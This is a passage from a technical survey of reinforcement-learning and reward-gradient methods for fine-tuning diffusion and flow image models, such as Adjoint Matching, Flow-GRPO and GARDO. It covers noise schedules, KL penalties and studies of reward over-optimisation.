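Continuous time shows no clear advantage when the number of sampling steps changes, either. A model trained with Adjoint Matching at 40 steps and sampled without noise had HPSv2 scores of 24.30 at 20 steps, 24.57 at 100 and 24.52 at 200, whereas DDPO lost two thirds of its gain at 100 steps. But DRaFT-1, which works on a discrete chain, was about as stable as Adjoint Matching, scoring 24.52, 24.24 and 24.18 at the same step counts. DDPO's loss may therefore have more to do with DDPO itself than with discrete time.

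### Which rewards it can use

Like ELEGANT, Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, so it cannot use, for example, a program that counts objects. But the reward does not have to come from human choices. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones, using features from an existing vision network, and then maximised its output with Adjoint Matching. If $q$ is the distribution of real pictures, the ideal reward is $\log(q/p_{\text{pre}})$, since the tilted distribution at $\alpha=1$ is then $q$ itself. On SiT, an image model that takes a category instead of a prompt, the Fréchet inception distance without guidance fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Scores from human-preference models also rose, although training had not used those models. Preference training may therefore work partly by adding realism that the model failed to learn from its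 pretraining data.

### Dropping the noise altogether

The memoryless schedule has practical drawbacks. Its early noise is enormous, and each update requires running the sampler and then going back through every step. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the schedule's guarantee but replaces the pretrained drift in the control problem with a linear one. A linear drift has the same derivatives everywhere, so the method can carry the gradient backward in time without running the network.

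Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, whose team includes Tang, gave up the guarantee instead. They add the control directly to the flow's velocity, without noise, and maximise

$$r(X_1)-\int_0^1F(\lVert u(X_t,t)\rVert)\,dt ,$$

where $F$ is an increasing function such as $F(y)=y^p/(p\lambda)$. With $p=2$, the best control is $\lambda$ times the lean adjoint. Larger values of $p$ spread the control more evenly over time.

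This penalty stays finite without noise, so training does change the pictures. But it is no longer a KL penalty, because it measures how hard the control pushes each picture, not how likely the result was before training. Guo and colleagues say that their method does not aim at the exact tilted distribution.

They also apply the control only to the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a flow model with 4 billion parameters, limiting the control to the final step cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds and gave a higher reward than the full version after the same number of updates. This one-step version is very close to DRaFT-1 with a penalty added, since both follow the reward's gradient at the end of the path.

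Guo and colleagues trained on HPSv2, so it was not a held-out reward here. They measured diversity with LPIPS, which compares pictures generated from the same prompt, and coverage, which indicates how much of the original model's range remains after training. HPSv2 scores in this table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | LPIPS diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
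| Pretrained model | 0.290 | 0.505 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.047 |
| One-step control, $p=2$ | 0.413 | 0.448 | 0.376 |
| One-step control, $p=6$ | 0.470 | 0.424 | 0.139 |

With $p=2$, the new method keeps much more of the original range but gains less reward. Comparing it with ReFL is fairer at $p=6$, where their rewards are nearly equal. At that setting, the new method no longer has an advantage in LPIPS. Its coverage is still about three times ReFL's, though far below its level at $p=2$. Part of the reported gain in diversity therefore comes from optimising the reward less.

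On SiT, Guo and colleagues also compared Adjoint Matching with and without noise. When the control covered only the last 10 of 50 steps, the two versions had almost the same HPSv2 score, 0.319 with noise and 0.316 without. The starting-noise bias apparently matters little for such short runs, which are far from the optimum the theory describes.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) restricts the early steps less drastically. It penalizes control more heavily early on, when the picture's contents are determined, and less towards the end, when detail is added. This is meant to preserve the mix of contents while letting the details improve. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and MNIST's handwritten digits, it balanced reward and variety better than Adjoint Matching. Those tests are much simpler than text-to-image generation, and reward models can be wrong about details as well as contents.

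### Many methods as one regression

By 2026, there were so many training methods that it was hard to see how they differed. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, showed that most of them train the score network on the same kind of loss. In its main part, leaving out a term that keeps the model near its previous version, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[C(t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t)-s_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t)-\gamma(t)\,\hat\Psi_t\big\rVert^2\Big] .$$

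Here $\hat\Psi_t$ is an estimate of $\nabla V/\alpha$, the best change to the score, and the weights $C$ and $\gamma$ determine how much each time counts. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the estimate:

- ReFL uses the reward's gradient at the predicted clean picture. This has little random error but a large systematic one at early times, when the prediction is blurry.
- DRaFT-K uses the gradient of the finished picture's reward for the last K steps and sets the estimate to zero before that.
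- Adjoint Matching carries the gradient back through the pretrained model.
- DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO multiply the reward by the noise that the sampler added at a step. This is right on average but very noisy, especially near the end, where the steps add little noise.

The common form explains why methods that use the reward's gradient tend to give early steps little weight, while improved policy-gradient methods tend to give little weight to late ones. Each type of method gives less weight to the steps where its estimates are worst.

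Lee and colleagues argue that improving those estimates is better. For several gradient-based methods, they replaced the gradient at the predicted picture with the gradient at the finished picture and gave early steps more weight. The reward then rose faster, with a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the pretrained model. For policy gradients, they generated more continuations from the steps that mattered most. A medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5 model trained this way scored 0.97 on GenEval, using an estimated fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO.

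In this scheme, how a method estimates the slope of the value function, and at which times, matters more than whether it starts from a chain of steps or from an SDE. The scheme does not cover methods that learn directly from people's choices, such as Diffusion-DPO. Lee and colleagues say that their changes do not eliminate reward hacking. The target $s_{\text{pre}}+\nabla V/\alpha$ depends on the learned reward, so a better estimate of it also reproduces the reward model's mistakes more faithfully.

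## Adding randomness to flow models: Flow-GRPO

Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, so it cannot use a program that counts the objects in a picture as its reward. Policy gradients can, but DDPO and DPOK rely on the noise that a diffusion sampler adds at every step. By 2025, many leading image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, were flow models, which normally start from noise and add none afterwards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted policy gradients to flow models.

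Noise-free sampling makes it hard to use a policy gradient for two reasons. First, each ODE step has only one possible outcome, so it has no usable probability density. The finished image does have a density, but calculating it takes a lot of compute because it requires tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along the whole path. Second, reinforcement learning requires trying different actions and comparing the results, but a flow model's only source of variation is the starting noise.

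### Turning the ODE into an SDE

The solution is the generating SDE from the first section. It adds noise at the level $\sigma$ and changes the drift from $v$ to $v+\tfrac12\sigma^2s$, where $s$ is the score, so the noisy images keep the distributions they have under the ODE. No new network is necessary, because the velocity already determines the score through $s=(tv-x)/(1-t)$. With noise at $t=0$, the noise level that Liu and colleagues chose is

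$$\sigma(t)=a\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}} ,$$

where $a$ is a constant. The SDE then takes a simple form:

$$dX_t=\left[\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)v(X_t,t)-\frac{a^2}{2}\,\frac{X_t}{t}\right]dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t .$$

In a step of length $h$, the next image is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2h$ in each number and mean

$$\mu_\theta=x+h\left[\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)v_\theta(x,t,c)-\frac{a^2}{2}\,\frac{x}{t}\right].$$

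This is the kind of step that DDPO needs, so its probability ratios and clipping carry over unchanged. The KL divergence between a step of the trained model and the same step of the pretrained one also has a simple formula:

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2h}=h\,\frac{(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2 .$$

The factor that depends on $a$ has a minimum of 1 at $a=\sqrt2$ and equals 1.58 at $a=0.7$. It grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, as in *Scores as Actions*.

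### How much noise

Squaring the noise level gives $\sigma^2=a^2(1-t)/t$, which equals the memoryless schedule, $\sigma^2=2(1-t)/t$, when $a=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Liu and colleagues used $a=0.7$, which gives about a quarter of the memoryless variance. They chose this value because it made training fast. With $a=0.1$ the reward rose slowly, and $a=1$ was no better than 0.7. Much more noise degraded the images so badly that the reward was zero and training failed.

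The one-number example shows two consequences of using less noise than the memoryless schedule. In this example, the pretrained model's outputs follow a standard Gaussian, the reward is $x$ and $\alpha=1$, so the tilted distribution has mean 1.

In a computer simulation, the finished number may still depend on the starting noise. In exact continuous time it would not, because the level of added noise is infinite at $t=0$ and erases the start for any $a>0$. A simulation has to begin with a finite level, and with $a=0.7$ the start is erased slowly. If noise is added only from $t=0.1$ onward, the correlation between start and finish is 0.58 for $a=0.7$ and 0.11 for $a=\sqrt2$. The best control then moves the mean to 0.66 for $a=0.7$ and 0.99 for $a=\sqrt2$, instead of 1.

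The other consequence is that the mean changes when people switch the noise off after training. If the sampler follows the SDE exactly with $a=0.7$, the best control gives the correct mean of 1 with noise, but a mean of $2/(1+a^2/2)$, or 1.61, without it. If the noise starts at $t=0.1$, the two errors happen to offset each other, and the noise-free mean is 0.67, which is close to the noisy mean but still too low.

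So Flow-GRPO would not learn the tilted distribution even with perfect training. This may matter little in practice, because real runs stop long before reaching an optimum. Guo and colleagues compared Adjoint Matching with and without noise in short runs, and the scores were almost the same.

### Comparing pictures made for the same prompt

DDPO's running record of rewards for each prompt is of little use when most prompts come up once or never. Flow-GRPO takes its alternative from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for language models. The model generates a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt, and the advantage of picture $i$ is

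$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

This works even if a prompt comes up only once, and it needs no value network.

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with ten characters of text, and the reward is the share of characters that need no correction. Four pictures with nine, eight, seven and four errors get the rewards in the table. The rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.187.

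| Picture | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.60 |

Training makes every step of the fourth picture's path more likely and every step of the first two pictures' paths less likely. The third picture has no effect, although it is better than the first two.

Rewards of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.96 would produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the model keep learning when the pictures are nearly equally good, but it also magnifies tiny differences that may be reward model errors. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

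The full objective averages PPO's clipped term over all pictures and steps and subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence of each step. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 pictures and trained LoRA weights. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for rule-based rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. Since the advantages are measured in standard deviations of the reward, $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha=\beta\times\text{std}$ in the usual objective. At $\beta=0.04$, the tilted distribution would multiply a picture's odds by $e^{25}$ for each standard deviation of extra reward. As with DPOK, the optimum would contain almost only top-scoring pictures, so any protection must come from how the penalty slows and redirects training before it reaches that optimum.

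### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Generating the pictures takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues generated their training pictures in ten steps instead of the 40 that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses. With noise added, colours drift and fine details blur in ten-step pictures, but in 40 steps the noisy and noise-free samplers gave pictures that looked the same.

The poor quality of the training pictures mattered little, presumably because GRPO only compares them with others of the same kind. In tests without a KL penalty, cutting the number of steps from 40 to ten made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks without lowering the final reward. Cutting it to five did not reliably speed up training further and sometimes slowed it down.

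The trained model keeps very large gains when it generates in 40 steps again. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the claim behind *Score as Action*, that discrete-time training ties the improvement to its own step count, because Flow-GRPO also defines its actions on a fixed grid of steps. Liu and colleagues do not report the trained model's scores at ten steps, so some of the gain may still be lost in the change from ten steps to 40. But the loss reported for DDPO at 100 steps concerned gains of a few hundredths of a point on a single prompt, which are far smaller than the improvement that remains here.

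### Rewards based on rules

Liu and colleagues trained separate models on three tasks, two of which use rules to compute the reward. For the GenEval task, an object detector finds the objects in the picture, and a program compares them with the prompt. A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. For position and colour, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for placing or colouring them correctly. Text rendering uses the reward from the example above.

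GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while GPT-4o, the next-best model in the comparison, scored 84%. Object placement improved the most, from 24% to 99%, followed by counting, from 50% to 95%. Accuracy in rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with the test prompts removed, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with the test. Further checks suggest the model learned something more general. After training on 60 types of object, it scored 90% on 20 others, up from 64%. A model trained only to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for spatial relations nearly doubled, while the score for texture fell slightly.

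These rewards measure only whether a picture is correct, so an ugly picture can still score well. To check for this, the researchers generated pictures from DrawBench's prompts and rated them with models that weren't used in training. The table includes scores from two of these models: DeQA, which detects distortions and damaged textures, and ImageReward.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
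|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 63% GenEval, 59% text, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the KL penalty, the GenEval model scored just as well on the detector's checks but made much worse pictures. With the penalty, image quality stayed nearly the same and ImageReward rose. This is some of the clearest evidence for a KL penalty, because the two models reached the same reward. The penalised run took longer to reach it, and Liu and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the penalty does more than stop training early.

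### A learned reward

The third task, training on PickScore, is the only one of the three that concerns human preferences. The jumps from 63% to 95% and from 59% to 92% were on the other two tasks, so they are not evidence about preference training, where the reward may be wrong. With the KL penalty, PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. PickScore predicts that, with a difference of 1.59, users would choose the new picture about 83% of the time, but Liu and colleagues did not test this prediction with users.

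In the PickScore run without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The ratings in the table do not show this because each measure scores one picture at a time. Both PickScore runs score better than the original model on every measure, and their scores are almost equal. Keeping the penalty prevented the collapse and lowered PickScore by only 0.10 points. The evidence for the collapse consists of example pictures, without a numerical measure of diversity.

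Liu and colleagues suspect that the ratings held up because they overlap with PickScore. ImageReward was also trained on people's choices between pictures, so it is a weak check on a model trained with PickScore. They report "very little reward hacking" in their abstract but add in their conclusion that it still occurs for certain prompts.

Flow-GRPO also beat simpler methods by a wide margin on the PickScore and GenEval tasks. The simpler methods included fine-tuning on the best picture of each group, reward-weighted regression, and Flow-DPO, which learns from the best and worst picture of each group. Flow-DPO came second when its training kept using new pictures from a recent version of the model. Reward-weighted regression did not improve over time, much as in the DDPO experiments.

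### Training with noise and sampling without it

People who train with noise usually generate without it, since that takes fewer steps and gives more consistent results. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much this switch lowers the reward in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. Their group includes the team that wrote *Score as Action*, and they use the same noise scale as that paper, in which $\eta=1$ is DDPM's level. Since $a=\sqrt2\,\eta$, Flow-GRPO's setting corresponds to $\eta\approx0.5$.

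They call the difference in average reward between the two samplers the reward gap. It is zero for a perfect pretrained model. After fine-tuning, the trained score may not match the true score of the noisy images, so the extra noise and drift may no longer cancel.

Sheng and colleagues first calculate the gap for images consisting of a single number, with Gaussian data and the reward $-(x-1)^2$. If the noising process only adds noise, the gap is at most about $1/(2T)$, where $T$ is the length of the process. If the process also shrinks the image, as in DDPM, the gap is at most about $\tfrac12e^{-T^2/2}$. (The theorem has $e^{-T^2}$, but its proof supports only the weaker bound given here.) Neither bound depends on $\eta$, and both approach zero as $T$ grows.

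These results offer only limited reassurance, because in both examples training can adjust only one number, and the score always changes exactly as it would if the data had shifted. Such a score is correct for the shifted data, so nearly any noise level gives the right distribution, and the small remaining gap comes from the starting noise. Training with the usual path penalty leads to a score of this form only at $\eta=1$. At Flow-GRPO's noise level, the two samplers can be far apart, with means of 1 and 1.61 in the one-number example.

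The other bound covers more general models. Assume that the score of two images differs by at most $L$ times their distance, that its mean square is at most $A$, and that the process has length 1. Sheng and colleagues then prove that

$$W_2\le C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A} .$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the pictures from one sampler would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, the reward gap is at most $L_r$ times this bound. In the proof, the constant $C$ grows exponentially with $L$, so the bound may be far larger than any real gap. The bound also grows with $\eta$ for a perfect pretrained model, whose true gap is always zero.

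The experiments are more useful. Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with DDPO for 200 steps at three noise levels. The average reward started at 0.32.

| Noise scale η in training | ImageReward, sampling without noise | ImageReward, sampling with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Switching the noise off lowered the score by about a tenth of a point, and most of the improvement remained. The best results came from slightly more noise than DDPM uses, though the differences between settings are small and the table has no margins of error. With training on PickScore instead, the three noise levels gave nearly the same results.

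In a longer run on PickScore with $\eta=1.2$, the gap in ImageReward shrank from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 steps, then jumped to 0.564 by step 1,476, when the reward collapsed. Since the gap was already 0.160 before fine-tuning, finite steps and an imperfect network must cause a good part of the measured gap. The gap in PickScore, the training reward, fluctuated without a clear trend, from 0.115 at the start to 0.178 at step 800 and 0.090 at step 1,400.

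Sheng and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, a faster variant of Flow-GRPO that adds noise only in a moving window of steps, and the gap again settled near zero. When training used $\eta=1.2$, images made without noise even scored higher on ImageReward than those from the mixed sampler. Training with noise and sampling without it therefore seems to work well in practice, but the bounds do not explain why.

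### DanceGRPO and Neighbor GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* prompted a lot of similar work. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this research since mid-2025, with uses in video, speech, 3D objects and robot control.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), developed at about the same time, also turns the ODE into an SDE and compares pictures within a group. It trains on more than 10,000 prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it raised the score on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297.

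Unlike Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO leaves out the KL penalty, which made little difference in its tests, and gives all pictures in a group the same starting noise. With separate starting noise, its video models became unstable and over-optimised the reward, possibly because some starting noise leads to better results whatever the model does later. Sharing the noise would remove this source of luck from the comparison.

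Training on HPSv2.1 alone also gave the pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. On FLUX, it raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP's text-matching score as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687 but HPSv2.1 only to 0.343. The researchers add the advantages from the two rewards instead of the rewards themselves, so that the reward with the larger scale does not dominate.

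Reinforcement learning on a flow model does not strictly require an SDE. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, vary only the starting noise. They take one sample of noise $\epsilon^*$ and make a group of similar ones,

$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,\epsilon^*+\sigma\,\delta^{(i)} ,$$

where each $\delta^{(i)}$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is now a constant, for example 0.3. The ODE turns each into a picture. Training then picks one path as the anchor and treats the anchor as if it could jump to any path $i$ in the group, with probability

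$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t^{(i)}-x_t^{\theta}\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_k\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t^{(k)}-x_t^{\theta}\rVert^2\big)} ,$$

where $x_t^{\theta}$ is the anchor's noisy image. Raising the probability of paths with high rewards pulls the anchor towards them, and lowering it for the others pushes the anchor away. No jump ever takes place during generation. The probabilities only provide something for the policy gradient to act on, so the update does not follow the exact gradient of the expected reward.

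Because Neighbor GRPO removes the noise, training can use fast ODE solvers, which usually do not work with an SDE. Its fastest version took 45 seconds per round of training on FLUX.1, compared with 238 for DanceGRPO. In a user study by He and colleagues, 46 people preferred Neighbor GRPO's pictures in 72% of comparisons with one SDE-based baseline and 61% with another. The study does not isolate the effect of removing the noise, because DanceGRPO's public model was not trained on the same three rewards.

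### What developers report using

Developers who describe their training seem to favour this family of methods. In the *Krea 2 Technical Report*, published in June 2026, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe two stages of preference training for the image company Krea's flow model. The first uses a variant of DPO, the approach behind Flow-DPO. They changed it because ordinary DPO often made both pictures of a pair less likely, which eventually caused visible artifacts. The second stage is a "GRPO-style" method with four rewards:

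- a vision-language model trained on preference data, for general beauty
- a list of requirements drawn up for each prompt, for following the prompt
- a reward for rendering text
- a model trained to spot structural errors such as extra fingers

The last one was needed because training on beauty and prompt-following alone produced pictures that looked right at first glance but had malformed limbs or distorted text, which general-purpose judges often missed. The team also drops prompts whose pictures all get similar rewards, since the model learns little from them. It trains without classifier-free guidance, but users can still turn it on afterwards.

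Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 in a similar sequence: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then MixGRPO with rewards for aesthetic quality, then further training, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts*.

The Krea report names no continuous-time training method. MixGRPO, like Flow-GRPO, takes its noisy sampler from continuous-time theory but trains with DDPO's policy gradient for a fixed chain of steps. Two developers are too few to represent the industry, but both used a GRPO-style method for part of their training. Such a method needs only reward values, so it can combine learned rewards with judges and rules that have no usable gradient.

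## High scores and worse images: studies of over-optimisation

When Flow-GRPO was trained on PickScore, its pictures lost variety, which was visible in example pictures but not in the scores. This is common with over-optimisation and makes it hard to study. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on several rewards and tracked eight automatic measures during training, along with the pictures themselves. Their model, Janus-Pro, doesn't use diffusion but builds a picture from discrete tokens, one after another, as a language model writes text. But the failures seem to come mostly from the rewards, which researchers also use to train diffusion models, so the findings probably apply to diffusion models too.

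### What each reward did to the pictures

Hong and colleagues tested four rewards on versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first was HPSv2. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to reward pictures in which it found the requested objects. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPSv2 with the detector.

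Each reward mostly improved the measures that resemble it. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of composition and agreement with the prompt. The pictures became bright and over-saturated, with objects in the wrong places, and the measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM rewards had the opposite effect. They produced simple scenes built around one object and lowered the HPSv2, aesthetic and DeQA scores.

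All four runs also produced structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the over-saturated colours and structural defects remained.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a clean and a defective picture for the same prompt, and people had labelled the defects. The table shows how often each reward gave the clean picture the higher score, counting a tie as half.

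| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so HPSv2 did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor tended to give the defective pictures higher scores. Grounding DINO and ORM were right about three quarters of the time when they scored the two pictures differently, but they gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. Adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 therefore leaves HPSv2 to decide most of these pairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026)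 attributes such failures to compressing many qualities into a single number, which can give very different outputs the same score.

A reward that is insensitive to defects neither penalises nor encourages them, so the test better explains why training failed to remove the defects than how they arose.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, an additional reward for pictures without visible defects. It needed only about 200 labelled pictures because the underlying network, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stays unchanged. A program improves the wording of the question instead. It starts with a plain question about unrealistic artefacts and collects pictures that the model classifies wrongly. A language model then analyses the mistakes and proposes new wordings, and the program keeps those that make the correct answers most probable. One of the resulting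 prompts mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", meaning no artefacts, out of the two possible answers:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}} .$$

The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures.

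| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

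Training on HPSv2 alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic than the original model's. By these ratings, combining HPSv2 with the detector worked better than using either alone, and the combination beat the original model on all three measures. ArtifactReward added most to realism but often lowered the aesthetic rating. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour.

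The smaller model started with much lower ratings, and training with each reward raised all three. HPSv2, for instance, raised its realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. A flawed reward can therefore improve a weak model overall, although it may harm a better one.

Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models that judge realism, so they may overlook the same defects. Hong and colleagues also do not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used to optimise the question, so the 80% accuracy may be an overestimate.

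### GARDO: penalising only suspicious pictures

The usual defence against over-optimisation is a KL penalty on every picture. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that this uniform penalty slows learning. As the trained model improves, it moves further from the pretrained one, and the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. The penalty also discourages pictures that the pretrained model rarely makes, including good ones. In their view, only pictures whose reward is too high need a penalty.

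GARDO looks for such pictures by comparing the training reward with two other scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. Let $w_r(x)$ be the share of other pictures in the batch that picture $x$ beats on the training reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ its shares on the other two scores. The suspicion is

$$U(x)=w_r(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_1(x)+w_2(x)\big].$$

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the aesthetic predictor has $U=0.70$. GARDO at first applies the KL penalty to the 10% of pictures with the highest $U$, then adjusts this share as the average $U$ rises or falls.

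This assumes that the two other scores do not share the reward's errors. The assumption is reasonable when the reward measures text accuracy, because ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor measure different things. It is riskier with a reward like HPSv2, because if all three scores are higher for over-saturated pictures, those pictures get a low $U$ and are not penalised.

GARDO also replaces the reference model in the penalty with a copy of the current model whenever their divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. This keeps the penalty from growing, but it also removes the limit on the total change. Suppose that a model with an ordinary penalty on every picture reached the tilted distribution before each replacement. Each round would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\alpha}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the model would follow

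$$p_n(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{nr(x)/\alpha} ,$$

just as if the penalty weight had been $\alpha/n$ from the start. In the example with plain and glossy pictures, one round at $\alpha=2$ gives 23% glossy pictures and four rounds give 86%. Replacing the reference thus limits how fast the model moves, but not how far it can go.

To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between that picture and its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad picture gains nothing from being unusual. The formula as printed usually shrinks positive advantages, and shrinks those of near-duplicates most, because the distances are usually less than 1. He and colleagues measured an average distance of about 0.22 between two of the original model's pictures for the same prompt,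 though they describe the method as amplifying the rewards of good, unusual pictures.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. These are their results after 2,000 steps on the GenEval task:

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
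| Uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as training without a penalty and did much less damage to the images. PickScore and HPSv3 are cleaner tests of this than ImageReward, which is not really held out because GARDO uses it to help decide which pictures to penalise. On both, GARDO ended slightly below the original model, while the uniform penalty ended above it. GARDO therefore reduces the trade-off between learning speed and image quality but does not remove it. It did better on the text-rendering task, where after 600 steps it had a text accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75, compared with 0.86 and 9.89 for the uniform penalty.

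The results are better evidence that a uniform penalty slows learning than that it blocks good solutions. Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval with a uniform penalty, given enough time. As evidence about exploration, He and colleagues offer a test in which they trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO with a strong uniform penalty 9%, GRPO without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. But after the same 2,000 steps, the strongly penalised model had also reached only 41% on the training task, against 77% for the other two trained models, so it may have needed more training.

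GARDO also worked with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that does not use step probabilities. It raised HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17, whereas training without a penalty lowered it to 5.66. Diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, even though GARDO includes a term meant to protect it. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1 on HPSv2, a learned reward, GARDO again did better than GRPO with a KL penalty on other automatic measures. They report no human ratings.

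### Are small score differences to blame?

Reward models often give similar pictures nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the small differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*, 2025) call this an illusory advantage and blame it for over-optimisation. To address it, they use UnifiedReward-Think to compare every pair of pictures in a group, and take each picture's share of wins as its reward.

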